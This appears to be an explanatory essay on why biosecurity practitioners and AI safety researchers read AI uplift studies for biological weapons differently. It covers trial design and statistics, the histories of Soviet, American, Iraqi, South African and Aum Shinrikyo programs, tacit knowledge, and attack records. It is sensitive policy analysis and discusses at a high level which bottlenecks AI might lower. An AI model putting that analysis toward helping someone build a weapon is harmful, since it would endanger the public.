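# Why biosecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers read uplift evidence differently

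## Who the two communities are and what an uplift study measures

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks, and let about half of them use AI chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, says in the same article that nobody should dismiss the success of the few novices who completed the tasks.

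The Active Site trial is an uplift study, an experiment that estimates how much an AI system adds to what a person can already do. Since about 2023, AI companies, government bodies and research groups have run such studies to judge whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. Two groups of experts read the results closely. Biosecurity practitioners work on preventing the misuse of biology, and include scholars of weapons programs, bench scientists, and specialists in arms control and health security. AI safety researchers study severe risks from AI systems at AI companies, evaluation bodies and institutes. The common view that practitioners are relaxed about uplift evidence and AI safety researchers are anxious about it is partly right, but membership of the two groups is less clear-cut than the labels suggest.

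### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI system than with the internet alone. Search engines already give anyone access to textbooks, papers and instructional videos, so a chatbot that correctly answers a biology question provides no uplift if the person would have found the answer anyway. Uplift studies are therefore usually randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the internet and only one of them AI, and compare their performance. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from the AI or from chance.

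Researchers often express the result as a risk ratio, the success rate in the group with AI divided by the rate in the group without it. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means that AI doubled the success rate. In the Active Site trial it was 5.2 percent divided by 6.6 percent, or 0.79. Torres and Righetti can both be right because Torres is talking about the difference between the groups, which was about nil, while Righetti is talking about the level that some people in both groups reached, which uplift does not measure.

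"The internet alone" is hard to define. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology and other fields, and they described comparison groups that had basic internet search, human experts or other software. Each choice gives a different uplift figure for the same AI system. People in the comparison group can also cheat, which patients in a drug trial usually cannot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the comparison group's laptops and network, but four of its 76 members still reported occasional use. The comparison also changes over time, because software makers keep building AI into everyday tools.

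Researchers separate novice uplift, the gain for people without laboratory training, from expert uplift, the gain for trained biologists. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report of an expert roundtable in Washington, makes a related distinction. It separates risk from "diffusion", where AI lets more people do something dangerous, from risk from "amplification", where AI lets skilled people do more than they could before. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For example, a chatbot that let thousands of biology graduates do what only a few virologists could do would be a case of diffusion, though none of the graduates is a novice. Roundtable participants associated amplification mainly with biological design tools, specialized programs that help scientists predict or design proteins and genetic sequences.

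Most of the public laboratory evidence concerns novices. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and employed Righetti during the trial, gives practical reasons for this: expert teams are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. But Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit. A reader who worries mainly about trained biologists can therefore accept the Active Site result in full and barely change their mind.

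### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence comes in three kinds, and they differ in how closely they approach real laboratory work.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, are the least direct evidence of uplift. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness and evaluates AI models for biological risk. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while the latest AI models score between 55 and 61 percent. Researchers can quickly rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears. For some years, as METR explains, companies could help rule out danger by pointing out that their models scored below human experts. That argument began to fail in early 2025, when models started to overtake the experts.

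A model's high score on a benchmark does not by itself establish uplift, because the test doesn't measure whether the model helps anyone. Novices who took the virology test with AI assistance scored 28 percent, which is above the experts but about half of what the models score alone. The comparison is loose, because the higher figure comes from the newest models, but it suggests that people can get much less out of a model than it can do alone. Some researchers have therefore had people take the benchmarks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone.

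In a planning study, people write a plan or answer open questions, with or without AI, and judges score the result. This comes closer to what a person would do with a chatbot, but nobody tries out what was written. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that PhD-level biologists using its models wrote better experimental protocols, and wrote them faster, than colleagues who had only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that every one of those protocols also contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. Readers can therefore take the result as evidence that AI helps experts or as evidence that the protocols would not have worked.

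Wet-lab trials, in which people handle living material, come closest. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the gap between a benchmark and a laboratory to the gap between memorizing the driver's manual and driving. An earlier trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. It defines "real uplift" more strictly than usual, counting an improvement only if the AI raises a beginner's practical skill to the point of competence.

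Trials like this are rare. Hong and colleagues note that earlier public ones were mostly pilots with ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. So the results that come closest to real work also go out of date fastest relative to the effort they take.

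Even a wet-lab trial only approximates a real attack. Active Site's trial used low-risk materials, and most of its participants were undergraduates. Paskov and colleagues point out that misuse studies cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and patience may be quite different. One of their interviewees added that a study has to narrow the possible routes to test anything, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

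### Priors, significance and power

Three ideas from statistics recur in arguments about these studies.

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. In the Active Site trial, the figure for the core tasks was 76 percent, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would still get a result this good or better about three times in four. The trial therefore showed no sign of uplift on that measure, but whether it gave good evidence of no uplift is a separate question.

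That depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power rises with the number of participants and is low when very few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited their trial's power, and Active Site adds that at such rates "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If about 6 or 7 people in 100 succeed unaided, a rough calculation from the group sizes puts the chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate below one half. The trial could easily have missed an effect that many people would consider important, though it would probably have caught a very large one.

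A prior is what a reader believed, and how strongly, before seeing the study. Researchers occasionally collect priors in advance. For the Active Site trial, they asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions) what they expected the trial to find (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

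A hypothetical example shows how priors and power interact. Suppose that AI either doubles novices' success or does nothing, and that one reader puts the chance of doubling at 70 percent and another at 10 percent. A study with 40 percent power then finds no significant difference. Such a study would find none 60 percent of the time if AI doubles success and 95 percent of the time if AI does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, both readers should multiply their odds on doubling by 60/95, or about 0.63. The first reader's estimate falls from 70 percent to 60, and the second's from 10 percent to 7. Neither has made a mistake, and they disagree almost as much as before. If the study had had 80 percent power, the same result would have lowered their estimates to 33 percent and 2 percent.

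Part of the disagreement over uplift evidence could persist even among careful readers because the studies are small. Readers also disagree about whether a given study is relevant to the risk they fear, since its models may be old or its tasks too easy.

### The two communities

Biosecurity practitioners tend to have trained in microbiology, public health, history or security studies, and to work in universities, government agencies and think tanks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, for example, recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programs, and Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan is a microbiologist. Practitioners usually ask who would want to carry out a biological attack, what such people have lacked in the past, and whether better instructions would have supplied it. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience,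 says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask about terrorism "why there is so little of it". Many practitioners also stress tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice or by working beside others and cannot get from written instructions.

AI safety researchers more often come from computer science, statistics or economics, and work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at nonprofits such as METR, or at public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They tend to start by asking what a model can do that its predecessor could not, what the next one will do, and whether anyone can still show that the model is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the worry behind those questions in an essay that Transformer quotes. He suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise average people in the world,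 and that if all of them get easy access to a means of mass killing, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

These are tendencies, and many people do not fit them. Amodei himself used to be a biologist. SecureBio belongs to both communities, since it writes benchmarks for AI models and employs bench scientists. For Rodriguez, Mak and Admans's *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), its staff and researchers from RAND, an American think tank, reread the transcripts of the Active Site trial. They concluded that wrong advice from the chatbots explains part of the poor result, which others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, both supported the trial. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 12 had subject-matter experts on the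 team.

Practitioners also disagree with one another. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, found its answers "chilling", while other experts say an attack would still require a great deal of expertise. The sharpest criticism of this reassuring view comes from people with laboratory careers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of collective bench experience at SecureBio to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers' inexperience.

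### The roundtable of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, brought more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government to Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, was a partner in the event and funded it. One stated purpose was to explore how the AI and biosecurity communities think about and assess risk.

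The participants broadly agreed that AI is changing biological risk but disagreed about how fast. Some thought AI tools could shorten the path to dangerous research. Others replied that tacit knowledge, variable experiments and poor data still constrain biology, so nobody can say with confidence how quickly AI help will turn into real ability. The organizers advised policymakers against assuming either that impressive output means real capability or that today's obstacles will last. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

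However, the event is weaker evidence about the two communities than its purpose suggests. The report attributes views to "several" participants or to "others" without saying which community they came from, so it does not establish that the experts' views differed by profession.

Yong-Bee Lim of the Federation is more direct in a background paper he wrote for the participants. He sees no agreement among the communities on which risks are most likely or which deserve priority, and he finds divisions within each community. On the AI side, some people expect artificial general intelligence to end humanity and others welcome it. In biosecurity, some experts think biological weapons are inevitable, some see significant barriers to developing them, and some combine the two views. For that three-way split he cites a 2011 article by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, which shows that practitioners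 disagreed about how easily terrorists could acquire biological weapons more than a decade before the first uplift study.

Lim also describes the stories through which governments and the public understand each field. For AI he lists an arms race between countries, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush, but not biological misuse. The stories about biology already include one of compounding catastrophic risk, which the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened, as well as hopes for greener manufacturing and economic growth. He warns that excitement over new technologies tends to bring alternating periods of strong and weak support, and wants work on disease surveillance and AI safety testing to continue steadily through both.

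Finally, he argues that intent matters as much as capability. An uplift study can't measure intent, because the researchers recruit volunteers, give them a goal and measure only whether they reach it. Someone who thinks the main constraint is a shortage of skilled people willing to commit mass murder will see a measured gain in skill as one part of the risk, and perhaps a small one. If they think instead that enough people are willing and have been held back by a lack of skill, they will see the same gain as most of what they need to know about the risk.

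## What the history of weapons programs is taken to show

Several governments and at least one terrorist group have tried to make biological weapons, and their history is part of the evidence on whether a lack of skill has kept people from making such weapons. Many biosecurity practitioners see this history as a reason to expect little harm from chatbots. They argue that past programs had money, staff and written protocols, yet most failed or took many years, so missing information was not what held them back. They conclude that a tool whose main contribution is information will not change much.

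The first two steps describe the past and rest on good evidence. The third and fourth are inferences, and most of the objections from the AI side concern them.

### What the programs achieved

The main source for this argument is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which compares what five programs spent with what they achieved. It draws on her oral histories of the American and Soviet programs, for which she and a colleague interviewed technicians and managers as well as scientists.

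| Program | Duration and cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Working weapons from several naturally occurring agents; work on engineered agents never got past the exploratory phase |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents |
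| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo (a Japanese cult) | 6 years, about $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts mistakenly came to see biological weapons as easy to make because they reasoned from nuclear ones. A nuclear program's first great obstacle is getting fissile material, which takes large, specialized plants. Biological materials and equipment are much easier to get because they have ordinary medical and commercial uses, so analysts concluded that the weapons must be easy to make too. In her view, the obstacle comes later, when people have to learn to work with living organisms that change, die and behave inconsistently.

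In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two examples of how long scientists took to learn weapons work. Vector, a Soviet laboratory that opened in the 1970s, hired leading virologists from the local university and had weapons scientists from another institute train them. The virologists still needed about five years to become competent. Former American weapons scientists told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents, although their program could draw on people from Harvard, MIT and Cornell.

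Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest case is the Soviet anthrax weapon, because the written information was about as good as it could be. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recounts that a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make it work. Achieving production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three further years of experiments. Even then, the result differed from the original design. She says the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

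Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for trained staff with a superpower behind them. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. The staff were helped by the arrival of people who could answer questions, see what was going wrong and suggest what to try next, and a chatbot, unlike a written protocol, can do some of that. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether a model is more like the protocols or the visiting colleagues. Even with those colleagues there, though, the staff spent three of the years on trial and error.

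### Skill that documents leave out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains these delays by tacit knowledge, which she thinks most assessments define too narrowly. She describes several forms. Personal knowledge is the skill an individual builds up over years of practice. Part of it is unconscious, so people may not know that one of their habits makes an experiment work. Others pick it up by working alongside them for a long time, often without either side noticing. Communal knowledge is created by a team together. No member holds all of it, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. There is also knowledge in how an organization works, meaning its habits of reasoning, how it divides up tasks, and whether people in one part of it can learn from people in another.

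She told Hear This Idea about a case that Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programs, had studied. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning a technique that was not secret and that students learn in class. He mastered it but could not repeat it when he went home. The scientists suspected that the water was different. Because he was a trained scientist doing civilian work and had received personal instruction, it is hard to attribute the difficulty to poor management or secrecy.

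Whether expertise is personal or communal also matters for policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take their skills to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this was right. She later concluded that the payments were fine at institutes where most of the expertise was personal, but a mistake where it was communal, because they kept the teams together.

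Joining the stages of the work is a further difficulty. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes several stages, each of which needs different specialists and can ruin what the previous stage produced. The American and Soviet programs both had agents that failed partway through, and at times they could not overcome contamination. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that assessments of new technology look mostly at the first stage, where someone designs or obtains an agent. The same complaint applies to uplift studies, whose tasks cover a small part of the sequence. Success on the tasks would not show that a person could complete the rest, and a null result would not show whether AI helps with planning and coordination later on.

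Secrecy makes all of this harder, especially if expertise is the main obstacle, because expertise is what secrecy damages most. To avoid detection, a hidden program separates its staff and limits what each of them knows, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that someone else in the program has the answer. Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between institutes and ran into trouble when they tried to increase production. Leaders of hidden programs also prefer people they can trust to people who know the subject, and a dentist once headed one of South Africa's facilities. In the Soviet and Iraqi programs, as in Aum Shinrikyo, staff who feared punishment reported false results to their superiors.

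### Aum Shinrikyo

Most of this evidence comes from states. The best-documented attempt by a terrorist group was made by Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a co-author and former US Navy secretary, led the project. Philipp Bleek, who worked on its early stages, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological program before.

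The cult tried several times to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone. Members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill either. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined. The cult probably never had an agent capable of causing harm, and even if it had, he thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage.

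Writers who use the case disagree about how expert the cult was. *Barriers to Bioweapons* classes its staff as novices. Danzig pointed out that the head of the biological work was a virologist working with bacteria. Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes a group with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. If a rich team of specialists failed, the obstacles must be very high, but if the cult relied on a few people working outside their own field, its failure is mainly evidence about amateurs, and a trained microbiologist might do much better.

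Aum's biological weapons program failed, but the cult also made the nerve agent sarin, and its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Both programs had the same leaders, secrecy and source of money, so bad management cannot be the whole reason the biological one failed. Danzig argues in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The comparison supports the argument from tacit knowledge quite directly, but it isn't a clean experiment, because the head of the biological program was working outside his field and the two efforts may have differed in other ways.

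People who cite Aum's failure for reassurance don't always mention what the researchers who studied the cult most closely concluded. Bleek finds grounds for "both comfort and concern". He thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty of the weapons, and that a later group might be less inept. Danzig was struck that the cult kept returning to biological weapons after each failure, and he compared living with such groups to Russian roulette. Police attention, although lax, made the cult shelve its programs several times, so outside pressure also contributed to the failure. One reader of Olvera's essay, who reported having worked with DNA, called the episode "freakish incompetence" and doubted that such incompetence would happen again.

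### Earlier predictions of de-skilling

Practitioners also remember earlier warnings. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, people have claimed since the 1980s that each new technology would remove the need for expertise and put biological weapons within reach of untrained groups. They said this about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now say it about AI. This recurring claim is the de-skilling narrative in her title.

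Besides failed forecasts, she cites a former student's study of how scientists use PCR machines, the standard equipment for copying DNA. The study found that the machine automates one step and leaves people to sort out the problems it creates. Ready-made laboratory kits also leave problems for people to solve, she told Hear This Idea. Scientists swap advice about them online, and one laboratory's fix often doesn't work in another. Libya and Iraq both bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found them still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them.

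Vogel makes a related argument about the people who assess the threat. In her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* she examines Soviet anthrax, two experiments in synthetic genomics, and the mobile weapons laboratories that the US government wrongly believed Iraq had. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of a talk on the book, she argues that social factors at the laboratory, organizational and political levels have shaped American assessments since the 1990s. According to Angeli Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk, Vogel thinks analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that goes with it. Someone who followed the Iraq episode closely has reason to be somewhat suspicious of a confident warning that a new technology makes weapons easy to build.

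The failed predictions are weak evidence against a new one if they show only that no wave of biological attacks followed, because attacks could be rare when few people want to carry them out, whatever the technology allows. The studies of how scientists use new tools are better evidence, since they directly examine whether expertise still matters. But a PCR machine does one job, while a chatbot can comment on every stage of a project, including the problems that the other tools create. Someone could therefore accept everything these studies found about machines and kits and still think AI is different.

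The same disagreement has come up in arguments over whether companies should release AI models openly. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, asks for evidence that a lack of information is "a significant blocker to the creation of bioweapons" before anyone restricts models for supplying it. A commenter with the username "a g" replied that the essay misses why models are useful. The commenter sees them as cheap experts and tutors that can explain an experiment's design to someone who would never have understood the textbook.

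### Brent and McKelvey's objection

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make the most developed case against the historical argument in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments of AI models underestimate the danger, largely because the assessors assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. RAND published a revised version later in 2025.

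Brent and McKelvey argue that tacit knowledge is by definition hard to put into words, so any piece of it that somebody does put into words is no longer tacit. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's blog post on their paper, they propose breaking what looks like one mysterious skill into separate capabilities, and they think AI models may be able to give guidance on each.

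Brent and McKelvey then cite cases in which people without formal training carried out complex technical work. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 with help from information on the internet, a task they consider more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They also cite a test of three AI models from 2024, from which they conclude that the models could accurately guide a user through a demanding piece of virology. They want better benchmarks built around what they call the "elements of success", but concede that it may already be too late for these to help much.

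Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this line of argument without naming its proponents. She accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but rejects the idea that all of it consists of laboratory tips that someone could write down. People cannot describe skills they use unconsciously, and no single person holds all of a team's shared knowledge. She adds that even perfect instructions are still only instructions, and that an untrained user cannot tell good ones from bad. She also notes that recent experiments have found critical errors in protocols and troubleshooting advice from AI.

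A physics story she told Hear This Idea helps show how much each side has right. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals that Western colleagues thought they must have invented. Later a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and showed how his colleagues had done it. The crystal hung from a greased thread, and the Russians greased it with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. A chatbot could pass on that trick in one sentence, as Brent and McKelvey would expect. But even after seeing it done, the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

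The Breivik case is weaker evidence than it looks. He made explosives, so Danzig's contrast between recipes and living organisms applies. Brent and McKelvey also chose him because he succeeded, and there is no count of the people who tried something similar and gave up. Breivik worked before chatbots existed, so if his case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult things, it shows that they can do them with the internet alone. That would raise one's estimate of the danger but not of the uplift from AI. As the blog post describes his notes, he had to make choices that depended on his circumstances and repeatedly fix unexpected problems, so he seems to have acquired tacit knowledge by himself. If so, the case suggests that the need for tacit knowledge delays a persistent person but does not always stop them.

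Brent and McKelvey's test of the models has a different weakness, which is that they assessed the models' guidance, as benchmarks and planning studies do, but not what a novice could do with it. The Active Site trial later tested novices with newer models and found no clear advantage.

Other writers accept the history and still expect AI to matter. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, SecureBio agreed that the need for tacit knowledge has historically hindered biological weapons, but warned that AI could lower the barriers for non-experts. Olvera thinks the barrier is real today but not permanent. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, combined with AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

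### How far the sample reaches

Five programs are a small and unusual sample. Four hid from other governments or the police, and several had poor leadership. The host of Hear This Idea raised this with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, suggesting that if a taboo weapon attracts dictators and cults, their failures may reflect the kind of people who have tried so far, and the next group might have a good manager. She replied that none of these programs started with the right expertise, and that secrecy pushes any leader to choose loyal people over competent ones. Her answer is reasonable for groups, because a capable leader would face the same pressure. It doesn't apply well to an individual or a pair of friends, who have nobody to appoint.

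The American program is the best test of whether good management would have made the difference. It had ample money and first-rate scientists, and no treaty yet banned the development of such weapons. Even so, its veterans spoke of two decades of learning. But the United States ended the program in 1969, and for roughly its first decade nobody knew the structure of DNA. It was the best run of the five programs, but because it ended first, it is the weakest evidence of what a competent team could do with modern biology. All five programs ended before search engines were in common use.

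Nobody knows which programs are missing from the list. Groups that gave up early would leave little trace, and counting them would make biological weapons seem harder to develop, while counting a government that had succeeded in secret would make them seem easier.

State programs are also an imperfect guide to what a small group would need. Military planners wanted agents that would survive storage, work reliably and fill large numbers of bombs, and the American program largely failed to meet its own military's requirements. A group that wanted to terrorize civilians could settle for much less. The time that industrial production took at Stepnogorsk may therefore overstate how long a smaller project would take. But a small group would lack Stepnogorsk's staff, budget and visiting experts, and would have to avoid the police.

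Aum is the closer comparison, but it is one case, and Bleek himself warns against generalizing from it. One failure in one attempt is very weak statistical evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the chance that the next comparable program succeeds at one in three. Hardly anyone on either side would accept a figure that high. Those who think the chance is far lower are relying on the explanation of why Aum failed, so the quality of that explanation matters more than the number of cases.

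### Which obstacles AI could remove

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said of course they could. She then asked him to describe how they would do it, stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know or someone else they would need. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

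If a project has to clear several obstacles in turn, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. With four obstacles and, for illustration, a 1 in 10 chance of clearing each, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If AI raised the chance at one obstacle to 5 in 10, the overall chance would be 1 in 2,000, which is still remote but five times higher. If AI instead raised the chance at every obstacle to 2 in 10, the overall chance would be 16 times higher, although no obstacle had become easy. Someone who looks at the final probability will say that little has changed, while someone who looks at the ratio will say that the risk has multiplied.

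The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent and that the group tries only once. But Aum tried repeatedly, which raises the odds of success, and a shortage of skill tends to hurt at every stage, so the obstacles are not independent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would welcome this sort of estimate. She told the Hear This Idea podcast that with each new technology people jump from zero to a hundred, when they should ask whether it helps by nothing, half a percent or 10 percent. She agreed that 10 percent would be a lot.

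AI is most likely to help with know-how that an expert could explain but that no document covers, such as why a particular experiment failed. AI models already outscore experts on SecureBio's troubleshooting questions. But this help is limited by users' inability to recognize wrong advice, which the rereading of the Active Site transcripts suggests was a real problem in 2025. This problem will matter less if models make fewer mistakes, so the part of the historical argument that rests on it could go out of date quickly.

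Manual skill comes from practice, which a chatbot can't do for anyone. But some tasks need much less practice than others, and many novices in the Active Site trial cultured cells successfully, with or without AI.

The effect on organization is harder to predict. Small groups have lacked the range of specialists the work requires, and recruiting them makes secrecy harder. One model can answer questions from many fields, so it might let a smaller group do the same work with fewer of the barriers that secrecy creates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably reply that communal knowledge comes from people solving problems together. Nobody has published a test of whether one person with a good model can do without that knowledge. AI seems much less likely to help with a leader's whims, subordinates who hide their failures, or the fear of a police raid, which caused much of the damage in the programs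 she studied.

She has said she would worry about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, although even that would solve only part of the problem. When the podcast's host imagined an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgment. Olvera disagrees with her on the facts, reporting that pharmaceutical companies and well-funded laboratories already use automated systems that reproduce some of the small judgments of experienced scientists, though experts have to calibrate them for each new task.

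### The prior that a reader takes away

Someone who accepts all four steps will expect a laboratory trial to find that AI gives novices little or no uplift, and will see a null result as confirmation. They will discount a high benchmark score because the test measures knowledge that can be put into words, which they don't think was the main thing weapons programs lacked. Another reader might accept the first two steps but think a chatbot is more like the visiting colleagues at Stepnogorsk than like the protocols. That reader will take the same score as a measure of how good a colleague the model is, expect uplift to grow as models improve, and take a null result to apply only to the models in the trial.

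The record supports a strong prior that written instructions alone will not let an untrained group produce a working weapon, and a weaker prior that they will not be enough for people with training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sorts the staff of past programs into novices, as in Aum Shinrikyo, scientists with relevant training but no weapons experience, as in Iraq and South Africa, and experts, as in the American and Soviet programs. Only the programs with experts produced weapons that worked, but they also had by far the most money, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of resources.

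She also says that civilian biologists would start much further along than novices, and former weapons scientists further still. Help from AI matters most for people who could succeed with it and would fail without it, and on her account they are more likely to be trained biologists than novices. Most public laboratory trials have tested novices, the group for whom this history gives the least reason to expect AI to make a difference.

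## What the rarity of biological attacks is taken to show

Biosecurity practitioners point out that many thousands of trained biologists could attempt a biological attack, and almost none have. Those who stress this conclude that attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry one out, and that a chatbot doesn't create more such people. AI safety researchers usually accept that attacks have been rare but expect AI to give the means to people who already want to attack.

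### The record

The number of biological attacks depends on what one counts. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on a 2015 analysis that lists 24 biocrimes (attacks with private motives such as revenge or money) from 1990 to 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism from 1972 to 2014. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events with biological agents from 1990 to 2020. These counts range from about 0.7 to about four a year.

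Very few people died in these incidents. The 2015 analysis lists one death from all the biocrimes, and only one of its 42 terrorist incidents killed anybody. In that incident, the 2001 anthrax letters infected 17 people in the United States and killed five. Many of the other entries are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. No publicly known deliberate biological attack in the past 50 years has come anywhere near killing 100,000 people, a threshold researchers often use for a catastrophe.

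Biological incidents happen about once a year but almost never kill anyone, so the record is weaker evidence than it first appears that few people want to kill with biological weapons. A person who mails a hoax probably wants to frighten people, not kill them, but some of the biological attacks that harmed no one were serious attempts, including Aum Shinrikyo's.

The record also leaves out plots that nobody heard about. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, and how many plotters gave up because the work was too hard, according to a summary by the Greek news site Enikos of a September 2026 New York Times analysis. The mix matters for AI because a good technical adviser could have changed the outcome if many people started and gave up on technical grounds, but not if hardly anyone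 started.

### Why practitioners think intent is scarce

Manheim answered his own question about why there is so little terrorism by telling Transformer that most people don't want to do it and "they're busy". People who do want to commit terrorism rarely have both deep biological expertise and the resources to use it.

The best numerical support for this is the number of people trained in biology. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, and the country has more people with advanced training in biology today than it had in 2001. Yet the anthrax letters of that year remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon.

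The number of trained biologists grew for 25 years and attacks by them did not become noticeably more common, which is real evidence about that group. But the number of doctorates may overstate how many people had the ability, because most of those doctorates have little to do with pathogens. Transformer's reporter, for example, has a PhD in neuroscience and could not make much sense of an entry in a public database of protein structures. If only a small share of the graduates could have carried out an attack, their restraint is less remarkable.

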